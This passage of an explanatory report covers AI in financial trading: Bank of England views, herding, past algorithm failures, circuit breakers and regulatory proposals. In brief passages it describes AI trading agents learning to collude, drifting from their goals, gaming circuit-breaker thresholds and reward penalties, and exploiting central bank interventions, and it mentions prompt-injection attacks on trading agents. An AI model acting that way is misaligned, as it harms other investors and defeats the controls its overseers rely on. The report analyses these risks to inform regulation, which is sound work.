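- Banks and insurers might use AI in decisions such as whom to lend to, and a common fault in their models could lead many of them to misjudge the same risk.
- Trading firms might take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress.
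- Many firms might depend on a few suppliers of AI services and be unable to switch quickly if one failed.
- Criminals and hostile states might use AI to carry out cyber attacks.

Only the second is directly about trading, and the committee's reasoning was close to Hall's first risk. It thought that using AI in trading could make markets more efficient, but that "more advanced" future strategies might amplify shocks and so affect how easily companies and households can borrow. It also pointed out that the system can be in danger even when every firm manages its own risks well. If 50 funds each limit a position to what they could safely sell in a day, none of those limits allows for the other 49 funds selling on the same day.

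The FPC was much less sure than Hall about where AI was heading. It described a wide range of possible futures, in some of which AI would not live up to its early promise. The supplier market could become more concentrated because advanced models are expensive to build, or less concentrated because many capable models are free to download. The committee therefore planned to improve its monitoring first and decide later whether markets needed further safeguards.

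Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee on October 15, 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He mentioned two possible future risks: herding, and closer links between important areas such as trading in British government bonds. If the Bank found a problem, it would usually raise it with the firms first and then with regulators. He said part of the job was to ask whether there was "a new risk we haven't thought about".

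### The argument about waiting

The Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to the risks of AI. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, rejected this in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was analysing scenarios, running simulations and working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The tests would focus on herding.

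In the Bank's defence, running a simulation is more than waiting, and it could hardly measure herding by AI agents in live markets while few firms were using them to trade. But simulations only help to identify a danger, and the committee could fairly point out that the FPC had put off deciding on new safeguards. Waiting does little harm if firms adopt AI slowly enough for regulators to notice a problem and respond. Suppose regulators need two years to agree a new rule and bring it into force. If autonomous trading spreads over ten years, they can safely start once it reaches a tenth of the market, but if it spreads in 18 months, they have to start before it begins to spread.

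One of the simulations, Project Logos, is run jointly with an arm of the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and researchers study which design features lead the agents to herd. This should be more useful to regulators than knowing only whether AI agents herd, because firms can change an agent's design. But like the experiments by Hansen and Lee and by Ross and colleagues, the project can only suggest how agents would behave with real money and real competitors.

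### 2026: from models to agents

By June 2026 Breeden was more concerned about how quickly the technology could change. In her speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, she said that advances that spring had surprised the Bank and that it should expect more surprises. She thought that if trading firms began to let AI agents trade, agents that responded alike to the same events could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drifted from their original ones.

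Breeden's proposed response went further than the one Hall had made in 2024. Hall focused mainly on what each manager should do to control a program, although he also wanted the FPC to watch for effects on the whole market. Breeden asked whether authorities could observe and contain the combined behaviour of many firms' agents. She suggested studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets needed new controls to halt faulty AI trading everywhere at once.

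She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does, and the arithmetic supports her. Someone who checked one order every ten seconds would get through about 3,000 in a London trading day, while a program sending 100 orders a second would place that many in half a minute. Managers can still be legally responsible, as Hall wants, for orders they never see, but this doesn't stop a bad order before it reaches the market.

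Hall returned to the subject in a talk at a workshop on quantitative finance on November 11, 2026. The Bank of England's *Speeches* list gives its title as *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, Hall said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The headline attributes the warning to the Bank, although it came from one member of the FPC.

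He had already raised the three dangers in his 2024 speech, where he cited the finding that collusion reduces liquidity. The main difference was the technology he had in mind. In 2024 he called his analysis an extended thought experiment about whether neural networks could become traders at all. By late 2026 many financial firms were using AI agents for other work, so using them for trading was a smaller step.

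### The November 2026 report

The FPC's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26 gave the committee's latest agreed view. The Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when many interact. In its summary, the committee linked this mainly to cyber attacks, technical failures and firms' growing dependence on the same technology and suppliers. It did not attribute any market fall to AI agents.

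Business Quarter reports that the committee also considered how agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose 200,000 customers of one bank each tell an agent to keep £5,000 of savings wherever it is safest. If a worrying report about the bank appears at breakfast, £1 billion could leave that morning.

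The committee judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. A survey of financial firms that the Bank and the FCA published in October helps explain both positions.

| How firms used AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people controlled | 80% |
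| To take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use agents in several ways. Like the Cambridge survey, this one does not show how many of the agents place trades. Its figures also can't be compared directly with those on autonomy in the Bank and FCA's 2024 survey, which counted uses of AI instead of firms. But if nearly half of firms already let agents act within restrictions, the FPC has good reason to pay attention to how firms set and enforce those restrictions.

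The Bank's judgement on trading therefore changed less than its tone. In October 2025 Hall saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, and in November 2026 the committee still considered the important uses of agents limited. The Bank grew more concerned because of new evidence that AI had become more capable and that agents were hard to control. This is a sensible reason to prepare earlier, but it does not show that trading programs have made markets less stable.

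### Traders that people cannot understand

Markus Brunnermeier, the Princeton economist whose account of forced selling helped to explain the 2007–08 crisis, raised a more fundamental worry with central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026. He argued that AI agents will understand people better than people understand the agents. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), was a working outline and gives his own view.

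Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one trader knows a fact that another does not. If a share jumps from $40 to $44, other investors may guess that someone has learned of a takeover bid, because they know what kind of fact to look for. Brunnermeier uses the term asymmetric understanding for cases where an AI agent buys for a reason that does not correspond to any concept people have. Investors then cannot work out whether the same jump means they should expect a takeover, higher profits or nothing in particular. He thinks this could make prices harder to interpret and so less useful as a source of information.

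Machine learning could make an AI agent's goals impossible to check. A fund can usually write a contract that gives a human manager better incentives, and can question her about her decisions. Brunnermeier argues that if people can neither fully describe an AI agent's goals nor verify them from outside, they may never discover that the goals are wrong.

Central banks sometimes keep traders guessing about when they will step in to support a market, so that nobody can rely on being rescued. An AI agent might learn from past interventions to predict the next one quite accurately, while the central bank could not predict how the agent would respond. Brunnermeier recommends that central banks adopt simpler, more robust rules and rely less on deliberate vagueness. He also wants some separation between markets, so that people could keep trading in one if the agents in another became impossible to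 understand.

His argument depends on agents that think very differently from people. Today's language models learned from human writing, and in Hansen and Lee's experiment they seemed to have learned the usual meanings of red and green. Trading programs that learn only from prices and profits fit his description better. In an early example, Thierry Foucault had difficulty explaining what the learning algorithms in his simulations did, although those algorithms were very simple and researchers could study them freely.

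### Two AI risks that are not about trading models

Much of what officials say about AI and financial stability concerns cyber attacks or the price of AI companies. Breeden called cyber attacks her "most proximate" concern, ahead of agentic trading. New models can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair them, but they have to be quick, because attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes. She also warned that hurried repairs could disrupt many firms at once, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Such a disruption could close a market even if people placed every trade by hand.

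Officials have also warned about investments in AI companies, but these warnings should not count as support for the view that trading programs are dangerous. Pablo Hernández de Cos, general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), presented its annual economic report in June 2026. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, Hernández de Cos (2026) listed vulnerabilities related to "AI exuberance" among the dangers to the world economy. The FPC's November report also described repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn, and growing links between the firms that finance them.

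The same report can contain all three warnings, so readers can learn little about a central bank's view of trading from a headline about its fears of AI. The risks also need different policies. A rule that pauses trading after a sharp fall might help with a wave of automated selling, but it would not fix a failure in a bank's computers or make an AI company profitable.

### Other authorities

Officials elsewhere have mostly made the same argument more briefly. The table compares a BIS annual report, an IMF report on financial stability, the FSB's 2024 report on AI, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, and a report by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB).

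| Document | Whose view it gives | Main concern about trading |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, June 2024 | The institution | Similar algorithms could worsen herding, runs and forced sales |
| IMF, October 2024 | IMF staff | Markets could become faster and more volatile under stress, and funds outside the banking system harder to monitor |
| FSB, November 2024 | The institution | Firms that use the same models and data could trade alike |
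| Barr, February 2025 | The speaker | AI agents seeking profit could adopt the same strategies and feed bubbles and crashes |
| ESRB scientific committee, December 2025 | The authors | AI could act very fast, and many firms could rely on similar models |

All five include some form of herding or similarity between models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials read the same research and attend the same conferences, and the Bank of England helps write the FSB's documents. None of the five measured how similar firms' trading models are, and Barr described his scenarios as hypothetical.

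The bodies differ more on other risks. The FSB gave as much attention to firms' dependence on a few outside suppliers as to correlated trading, and it also listed cyber attacks and poorly governed models. Its work in 2026 has concentrated on how firms manage their own systems, with 12 recommended practices on matters such as testing, management oversight and responding to incidents. These should reduce the number of faulty programs, but they do less to address the risk of sound programs all selling at once.

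ECB staff wrote in 2024 that AI's effect on the financial system would depend on how widely firms adopted it and how few suppliers they used. The ECB's best-known contribution since then is the redemption experiment by Anand and colleagues, which is staff research. Goldstein presented the simulations of collusion and manipulation at the ECB forum where Breeden also spoke, but that does not make his conclusions ECB policy.

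American officials' views have ranged from alarm to reassurance. In 2023, then SEC chair Gary Gensler, whose monoculture argument influenced much of this discussion, said it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within a decade. His forecast was much stronger than any in the table, and he gave it as his own judgement. Federal Reserve staff research has reached mixed conclusions. Seung Jung Lee co-wrote both the reassuring experiment on herding and the more worrying paper on agents that share a base model.

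### The case for calm

Several of the same institutions expect AI to make markets safer in some respects. IMF staff wrote in October 2024 that it could improve risk management, deepen liquidity and help firms and supervisors monitor markets. Better risk management would reduce forced selling. A fund that notices early that its position is too large can sell $5 million of shares a day for 20 days. If it notices only when its lender makes a margin call, it may have to sell all $100 million in a morning.

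Better forecasts could also deepen liquidity. They reduce the risk a market maker takes when it buys shares, which lets it offer sellers a better price. This benefit is easiest to get on ordinary days, when the forecasts are most reliable.

Some economists also hope that programs will trade less emotionally than people. Hansen and Lee's herding experiment partly supports this. But a program can rush to sell without emotion, as the Q-learning investors in the ECB experiment did, and a program with a strict loss limit sells when it reaches the limit, even if it forecasts a recovery.

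People who run trading systems are less worried than most officials. The industry body FMSB (2026) reviewed AI in trading to judge whether existing controls were suitable before asking for new ones. Breeden accepted the review's account of current practice, so supervisors and the industry differ mainly over how long that practice will last.

Hall has explained that trading firms might be careful without new rules because a program that behaves unpredictably can lose them a great deal of money. They therefore have many of the same worries as regulators. He thought this was why they had been slow to use neural networks for trading. But a firm does not bear all the losses its trades cause, so this incentive is incomplete. If selling at once saves a fund $2 million and costs other investors $10 million, the fund will still sell, even if it is well managed and its program works as intended.

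## Rules and safeguards, in force and proposed

Most binding rules on algorithmic trading date from the years after the 2010 flash crash. They cover all trading algorithms, so they apply to machine-learning models without mentioning them. They are fairly good at stopping one firm's faulty program, but do much less about sound programs that all sell at once or learn to trade like a cartel. Newer proposals address parts of these risks, though most are still only ideas.

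### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American market makers, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old program called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server.

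Power Peg filled a customer's large order by sending out many small ones. It should have stopped when the large order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the program. On the morning of the loss, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and did not stop sending small orders for them. Knight made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

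Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The same controls would work on a machine-learning model, although none was involved in this case. A limit on an account's holdings stops a program that exceeds it, whether the cause is an old counter or a neural network's mistaken forecast.

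### Which firms the rules cover

In the United States, the main rule is the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which binds brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must automatically reject orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. Brokers must control these checks themselves, even when the orders come from clients. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, still has a chapter on the rule and a new one on generative AI. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds brokers that the regulator's existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

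The EU's rules are more detailed. MiFID II, its main law on investment markets, has applied since 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the technical standard for algorithmic trading known as RTS 6, requires firms to test their algorithms, limit and monitor their orders, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and assess their own compliance every year. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and the FCA enforces them. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of trading firms' controls over their algorithms, and that year it said it did not plan extra rules for AI.

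The latest EU guidance is ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. It is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms. ESMA considers trading algorithmic even when a person approves each of the program's orders before it goes out. The rules do not cover a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then carries out the trade. A fund could therefore let a neural network choose all its shares and have a person place the orders, and RTS 6 would not require anyone to test the network.

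Hedge funds often trade through a bank's electronic connection to the exchange. If a fund is not a regulated investment firm, the bank alone is responsible for compliance. But each bank can check only the orders that pass through its own systems. A fund that uses three banks, each with a limit of $100 million, could sell $300 million of the same share without exceeding any limit.

### Testing before use

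RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm before they use it and again after any material change. They must also test that their systems can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

Machine-learning models are harder to fit into this scheme because firms retrain them so often. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting a model after retraining it, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If nightly retraining makes a program's typical order 1% larger each time, the order will be about 82% larger after 60 trading days. A firm could catch this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one rather than the previous night's.

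A firm doesn't have its rivals' programs, so it cannot include them in these tests. In the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, punishment strategies appeared only when programs had learned to trade against one another. A program tested alone could therefore pass every test and still learn to collude with other programs in the market, or sell at the same moment as many of them.

### Limits on each order

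Before an order goes out, the firm's systems check it against several limits. ESMA lists a range of acceptable prices, a maximum value, a maximum number of shares, a maximum number of messages to the exchange, and a cap on how often a strategy can repeat without a person's approval. Firms must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own. ESMA distinguishes these from soft blocks, which only warn traders.

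A trading error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows why warnings are not enough. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and an algorithm started selling the remaining $189 billion in pieces. Share prices in several European countries briefly plunged before the trader cancelled the order, after $1.4 billion of sales. British regulators found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and they fined the bank £62 million in 2024. ESMA's briefing came from a review of firms' controls that followed this crash.

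When a program splits up an order, firms also have to apply limits to the order as a whole. Suppose a program is meant to sell 100,000 shares in 200 orders of 500, but a fault makes it repeat the sequence. Every order would pass a limit of 1,000 shares per order. A check on the running total would stop the program at 100,000 shares, and would also have stopped Power Peg.

Even strict limits do little to prevent collusion that trading programs learn on their own. The colluding programs in the simulations made their extra profits by placing smaller orders than competing traders would, so a maximum order size would never have blocked those orders.

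### Monitoring and the kill switch

Once orders are in the market, European Commission rules require firms to monitor their trading and to have alerts that arrive within five seconds of signs of disorderly trading or a breach of their limits. At Knight's pace, a firm would make about 7,500 trades and lose nearly $1 million in those five seconds. If staff took five minutes to decide what to do, the loss would reach about $50 million. An alert therefore works best when a program acts on it automatically and staff investigate afterwards.

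A kill switch lets a firm cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately. ESMA has explained that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the switch need not be a single button. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also requires exchanges to make their members maintain a kill switch.

A kill switch cancels orders that have not yet traded but does not undo completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell a large unwanted portfolio. When a market maker uses the switch, it also withdraws its offers to buy. If 20 market makers' programs misread the same price jump and all their kill switches work, each firm limits its own losses, but sellers may find no buyers.

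### Price bands for single shares

Under a system known as limit up-limit down, American exchanges reject trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade up to 5% above or below that average. If they have averaged $40, they can trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

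The bands would have prevented the absurd prices of the 2010 flash crash. They move down as the average price falls, so a share can still lose 20% in an afternoon, but the loss takes longer and buyers have more time to respond.

Pausing many shares at once creates other problems. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Market makers value these funds by adding up the prices of the shares they hold. With so many of those shares paused, market makers could not do this reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

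In the EU, each exchange sets its own thresholds for interrupting trading. According to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025), ESMA's draft rules of April 2025 would have exchanges consider an instrument's liquidity, volatility and price level, and rely on statistical evidence where possible when they change a threshold. A 5% limit that suits a large food company would frequently interrupt trading in a small biotechnology company's shares.

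### Market-wide circuit breakers

The United States also pauses trading across its whole stock market after a large fall in the S&P 500 index. The table shows the thresholds for a trading day if the index closed at 7,000 the day before.

| Fall from the previous close | Index level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 6,090 | All trading stops for another 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
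| 20% | 5,600 | The market closes for the day, whatever the time |

If the index reaches 6,510 at 11 a.m., trading stops until 11:15. A further fall to 6,300 does not stop trading again, because each threshold can cause only one pause a day and the next threshold is 6,090.

A pause at 11 a.m. could reduce how much a fund that invests with borrowed money has to sell. If a fund had put $20 million of its own capital and $80 million of loans into shares that fell 7% with the index, its assets would be worth $93 million and its capital $13 million. It would have to sell $28 million of shares to bring its assets back to five times its capital. The pause would give it 15 minutes to find cash or ask its lender for more time, and would give other investors time to decide whether prices were too low. If buyers raised the reopening price by 3%, the fund would need to sell only about $17 million, but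 if no buyers appeared, it would still have to sell $28 million.

The current thresholds replaced higher ones that the 2010 flash crash had not reached. They have triggered trading halts four times, on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as investors reacted to the coronavirus. The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. At best, the pauses made the fall in share prices more orderly, and it continued until March 23, the day the Federal Reserve announced a large expansion of its support for markets.

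### How a circuit breaker can speed up selling

Investors who expect trading to stop may rush to sell first. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold. Suppose a fund has to raise $20 million by noon to repay a lender, and plans to sell gradually from 11:40. If the index is already down 6.5%, a pause could leave the fund with unsold shares at the deadline, so it sells everything at once. If several funds do this, their selling could trigger the pause.

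In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On January 7 the first pause came less than 15 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, prices fell the remaining two percentage points within minutes, and the market closed. The authorities suspended the system that evening. The thresholds were much closer together than the American ones, which probably made the fall worse.

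Cecchetti and colleagues cite Chen and co-authors (2024) on how sharply volatility can rise near a circuit breaker's threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They also cite Guillaumie and co-authors (2020), who used European regulatory data, as evidence that circuit breakers reduce volatility after they halt trading. The two findings are compatible, because a halt can calm a market even if the prospect of it caused some of the selling beforehand.

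Machine learning could strengthen the magnet effect, because circuit-breaker thresholds are public and a program trained on data that include halts could learn to sell shortly before one. Cecchetti and colleagues nevertheless recommend that authorities consider circuit breakers that cover more of the market and act more often, probably with the help of AI. They add that designers should allow for instability near the threshold and avoid driving trading to other countries. More frequent halts would give people more time to react to fast programs, but would also create more thresholds for those programs to anticipate.

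### The EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, adds little to these rules. Its strictest duties fall on makers of "high-risk" systems, who must show that their systems meet set requirements before selling them. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, though the EU reviews the list every year. If a trading system deals directly with the public, its provider may have to tell users that they are using AI.

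Adding trading models to the list would mean more checks on each model, but a model that meets every requirement can still sell stocks at the same time as competing models. The Act aims to protect individuals from harm, and Cecchetti and colleagues consider it insufficient on its own for most of the systemic risks they identify.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

In July 2023 the SEC, then chaired by Gary Gensler, proposed a rule on what it called predictive data analytics. Gensler had warned about many firms relying on the same models, but the rule addressed conflicts of interest between investors and the brokers and advisers who serve them. For example, a trading app might use a program to choose alerts that make customers trade more often, which earns the broker money but costs the customers. The broker would have had to remove that conflict or neutralise its effect, not just disclose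 it.

Brokers, investment advisers and two of the five SEC commissioners objected. They argued that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, that the SEC had traditionally allowed firms to address many conflicts of interest by disclosing them, and that small firms could not afford to check every tool. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under a new chair, Paul Atkins.

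The rule would have done little to reduce herding even if the SEC had adopted it, because it targeted conflicts of interest. Many advisers with no such conflict could still use the same language model and tell their clients to sell at the same time.

### AI agents for small investors

A year later, members of Congress asked the SEC to return to the subject. In the meantime, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the brokerage Public had begun offering AI agents to its customers on March 31, 2026, and Robinhood had allowed agents to trade shares from May 27.

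On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026), with five other Democrats in the House of Representatives, sent Atkins 13 questions about such agents. They asked whether the SEC had approved the new services, which limits on money and order sizes it required, and when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked about herding by agents trained on similar data and about agents acting on false information, including "prompt-injection" attacks, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or message. The lawmakers requested answers by July 31. A blogger at elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply by August 13.

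Atkins had set out his general view in May, before the letter, in a speech that gave only his own opinion. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy and that the SEC would not tell them which models to use. He accepted that errors could spread alarmingly fast if many firms adopted the same tools.

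His principle works well when a broker builds its own agent, but it is much less clear when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports that Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for "all risk for trades executed by AI agents", but expresses doubt that such terms settle the regulatory questions. If the agent's recommendations count as investment advice, the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool could be the adviser under the law.

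The market access rule still applies to these orders, because they reach the exchange through a broker. A broker can reject an agent's order for $5 million of shares from an account that holds $5,000. But if 200,000 agents each sold $5,000 of the same company's shares, every order would look normal even though together they would total $1 billion.

### Better management within firms

In a consultation dated June 10, 2026, the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), their topics include board oversight, model selection, data, explainability, human oversight and cyber risk. The FSB did not intend them as a new international standard.

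Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI systems and to manage outside suppliers more closely. If a language model's supplier discovered a serious fault, a firm could use its inventory to find within minutes every trading system that relied on the model.

Cecchetti and colleagues also propose changing firms' incentives. Companies that supply AI would have a financial stake in the results, and firms that use it would have to show that they understand the risks. Both measures could encourage more careful testing, but the first depends on clear law about who is responsible when AI causes harm, which does not yet exist. They also suggest labeling investment funds whose strategies AI determines, which would help customers choose. However, they note in the same report that people quickly lose trust in algorithms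 after an error, so in a crisis, a large loss at one AI fund might lead investors to withdraw money from every labeled fund.

### Finding shared suppliers

Supervisors need to know which firms depend on the same models to judge the danger of herding. In October 2024, IMF staff recommended that authorities require more disclosure about AI from hedge funds and other investors outside the banking system. In a 2025 technical note, Lim and colleagues also called for close monitoring where AI systems become concentrated among exchanges or large firms that offer many financial services.

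The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act gives authorities some oversight of important technology suppliers. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the law is meant to keep suppliers' services running and does not address the systemic risks those suppliers create. For example, many funds using the same language model can receive the same bad advice even if the service is never interrupted.

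To be useful, disclosure would also have to cover the suppliers' own suppliers. The EU has a partial basis for this in MiFID II, which requires firms to identify the algorithm behind each order. Supervisors could also ask firms to report which base model and data each algorithm uses, then check whether algorithms with the same base model tend to sell together.

The reports should probably be confidential. If everyone knew that funds with a third of the market used the same model, a trader could run that model, predict the funds' orders and trade ahead of them.

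### Stress tests with simulated agents

The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) explains how the central banks' simulation of herding will work. The researchers will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with ones based on language models, under the same controlled conditions. They will observe how the language models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints. The researchers intend other projects to reuse the simulated market.

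The Bank of England has already run stress exercises with several rounds, in which real firms learn what others have done and respond. Breeden wants AI to transform this work. Combining these exercises with simulations could be valuable, because the danger comes from the second and third rounds of selling. A simulation could show, for example, whether a 3% fall leads agents to sell another 1% or another 10%.

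Project Logos is less suited to studying the other two risks. To study forced selling, researchers would have to add lenders, borrowing limits and market makers with limited capacity. To study learned collusion, they would need programs that learn from one another's trades over long periods. Ideally they would use copies of firms' actual programs, which firms would be reluctant to hand over.

### Public aims in an agent's goals

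Breeden's idea of including public policy objectives in agents' goals could take a simple form. The reward of a program that learns by trial and error would be its profit minus some of the harm to others:

reward = profit − *w* × cost to other investors

The weight *w* sets how much the harm counts. If selling at once saves a fund $2 million but costs other investors $10 million, a program with *w* at zero sells at once. With *w* at 0.25, the reward for selling at once is −$0.5 million, so the program waits. The decision changes at any weight above 0.2, because the reward is then negative.

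The formula would be hard to apply. The cost to others depends on what prices would have done without the sale, which nobody can observe. Firms would also lose money by adopting it if their rivals did not, so regulators would have to require it and check that programs followed it after further training.

A penalty could even make collusion worse. A regulator might measure harm roughly by how much a program's orders move prices, but a program can reduce that effect by trading less, much as the colluding programs did. Prices would then reflect less of the programs' information. Applying the penalty only when markets were under stress would reduce this side effect, but programs might learn to sell just before the penalty applied.

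### A market-wide stop for faulty AI

Breeden's idea of a market-wide control on faulty AI trading is the only proposal here aimed directly at a fault that many firms share. It would fall somewhere between a circuit breaker, which stops everyone from trading, and a kill switch, which stops one firm.

Whether stopping AI programs helped would depend on whether they were mostly buying or selling. Suppose investors want to sell $120 million of a company's shares and buy $80 million, leaving $40 million of unmatched selling. If AI programs account for $80 million of the sell orders and $50 million of the buy orders, stopping them reduces the unmatched selling to $10 million. But if they account for $30 million of the sell orders and $50 million of the buy orders, stopping them increases the unmatched selling to $60 million.

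Authorities would have to work out within minutes which orders depend on which AI model, and exchange records do not currently show this. Until they do, a stop on trading would have to cover all firms or whole categories of them. Reporting shared AI suppliers is therefore a first step towards a more targeted stop as well.

### Limits on borrowing and help with liquidity

A limit on leverage is the most direct protection against forced selling, because the less a fund has borrowed, the less it must sell after a loss. The limit works even if regulators don't know what kind of model a fund uses. It has to leave room for losses, though, because a fund already at the legal maximum must sell after any loss.

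Cecchetti and colleagues think the existing tools, including limits on leverage and rules on collateral, are probably sufficient if regulators adjust them for the speed and scale of AI. They suggest reviewing how much capital and cash financial firms must hold, and whether central banks can lend quickly enough and to enough kinds of institution in a fast crisis. Central banks might use AI to run their lending faster than people can. That would help financially sound firms that need cash within minutes, but trading programs could predict and exploit automated lending.

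IMF staff recommended in 2024 that authorities review circuit breakers and collateral rules for markets in which AI makes prices move faster. Steadier demands for collateral would reduce forced selling. If a lender asks for 10% in calm markets and 20% in a crisis, a fund with $100 million of shares must suddenly find another $10 million. If the lender had asked for 15% throughout, the fund would have borrowed less in good times and would avoid the extra demand.
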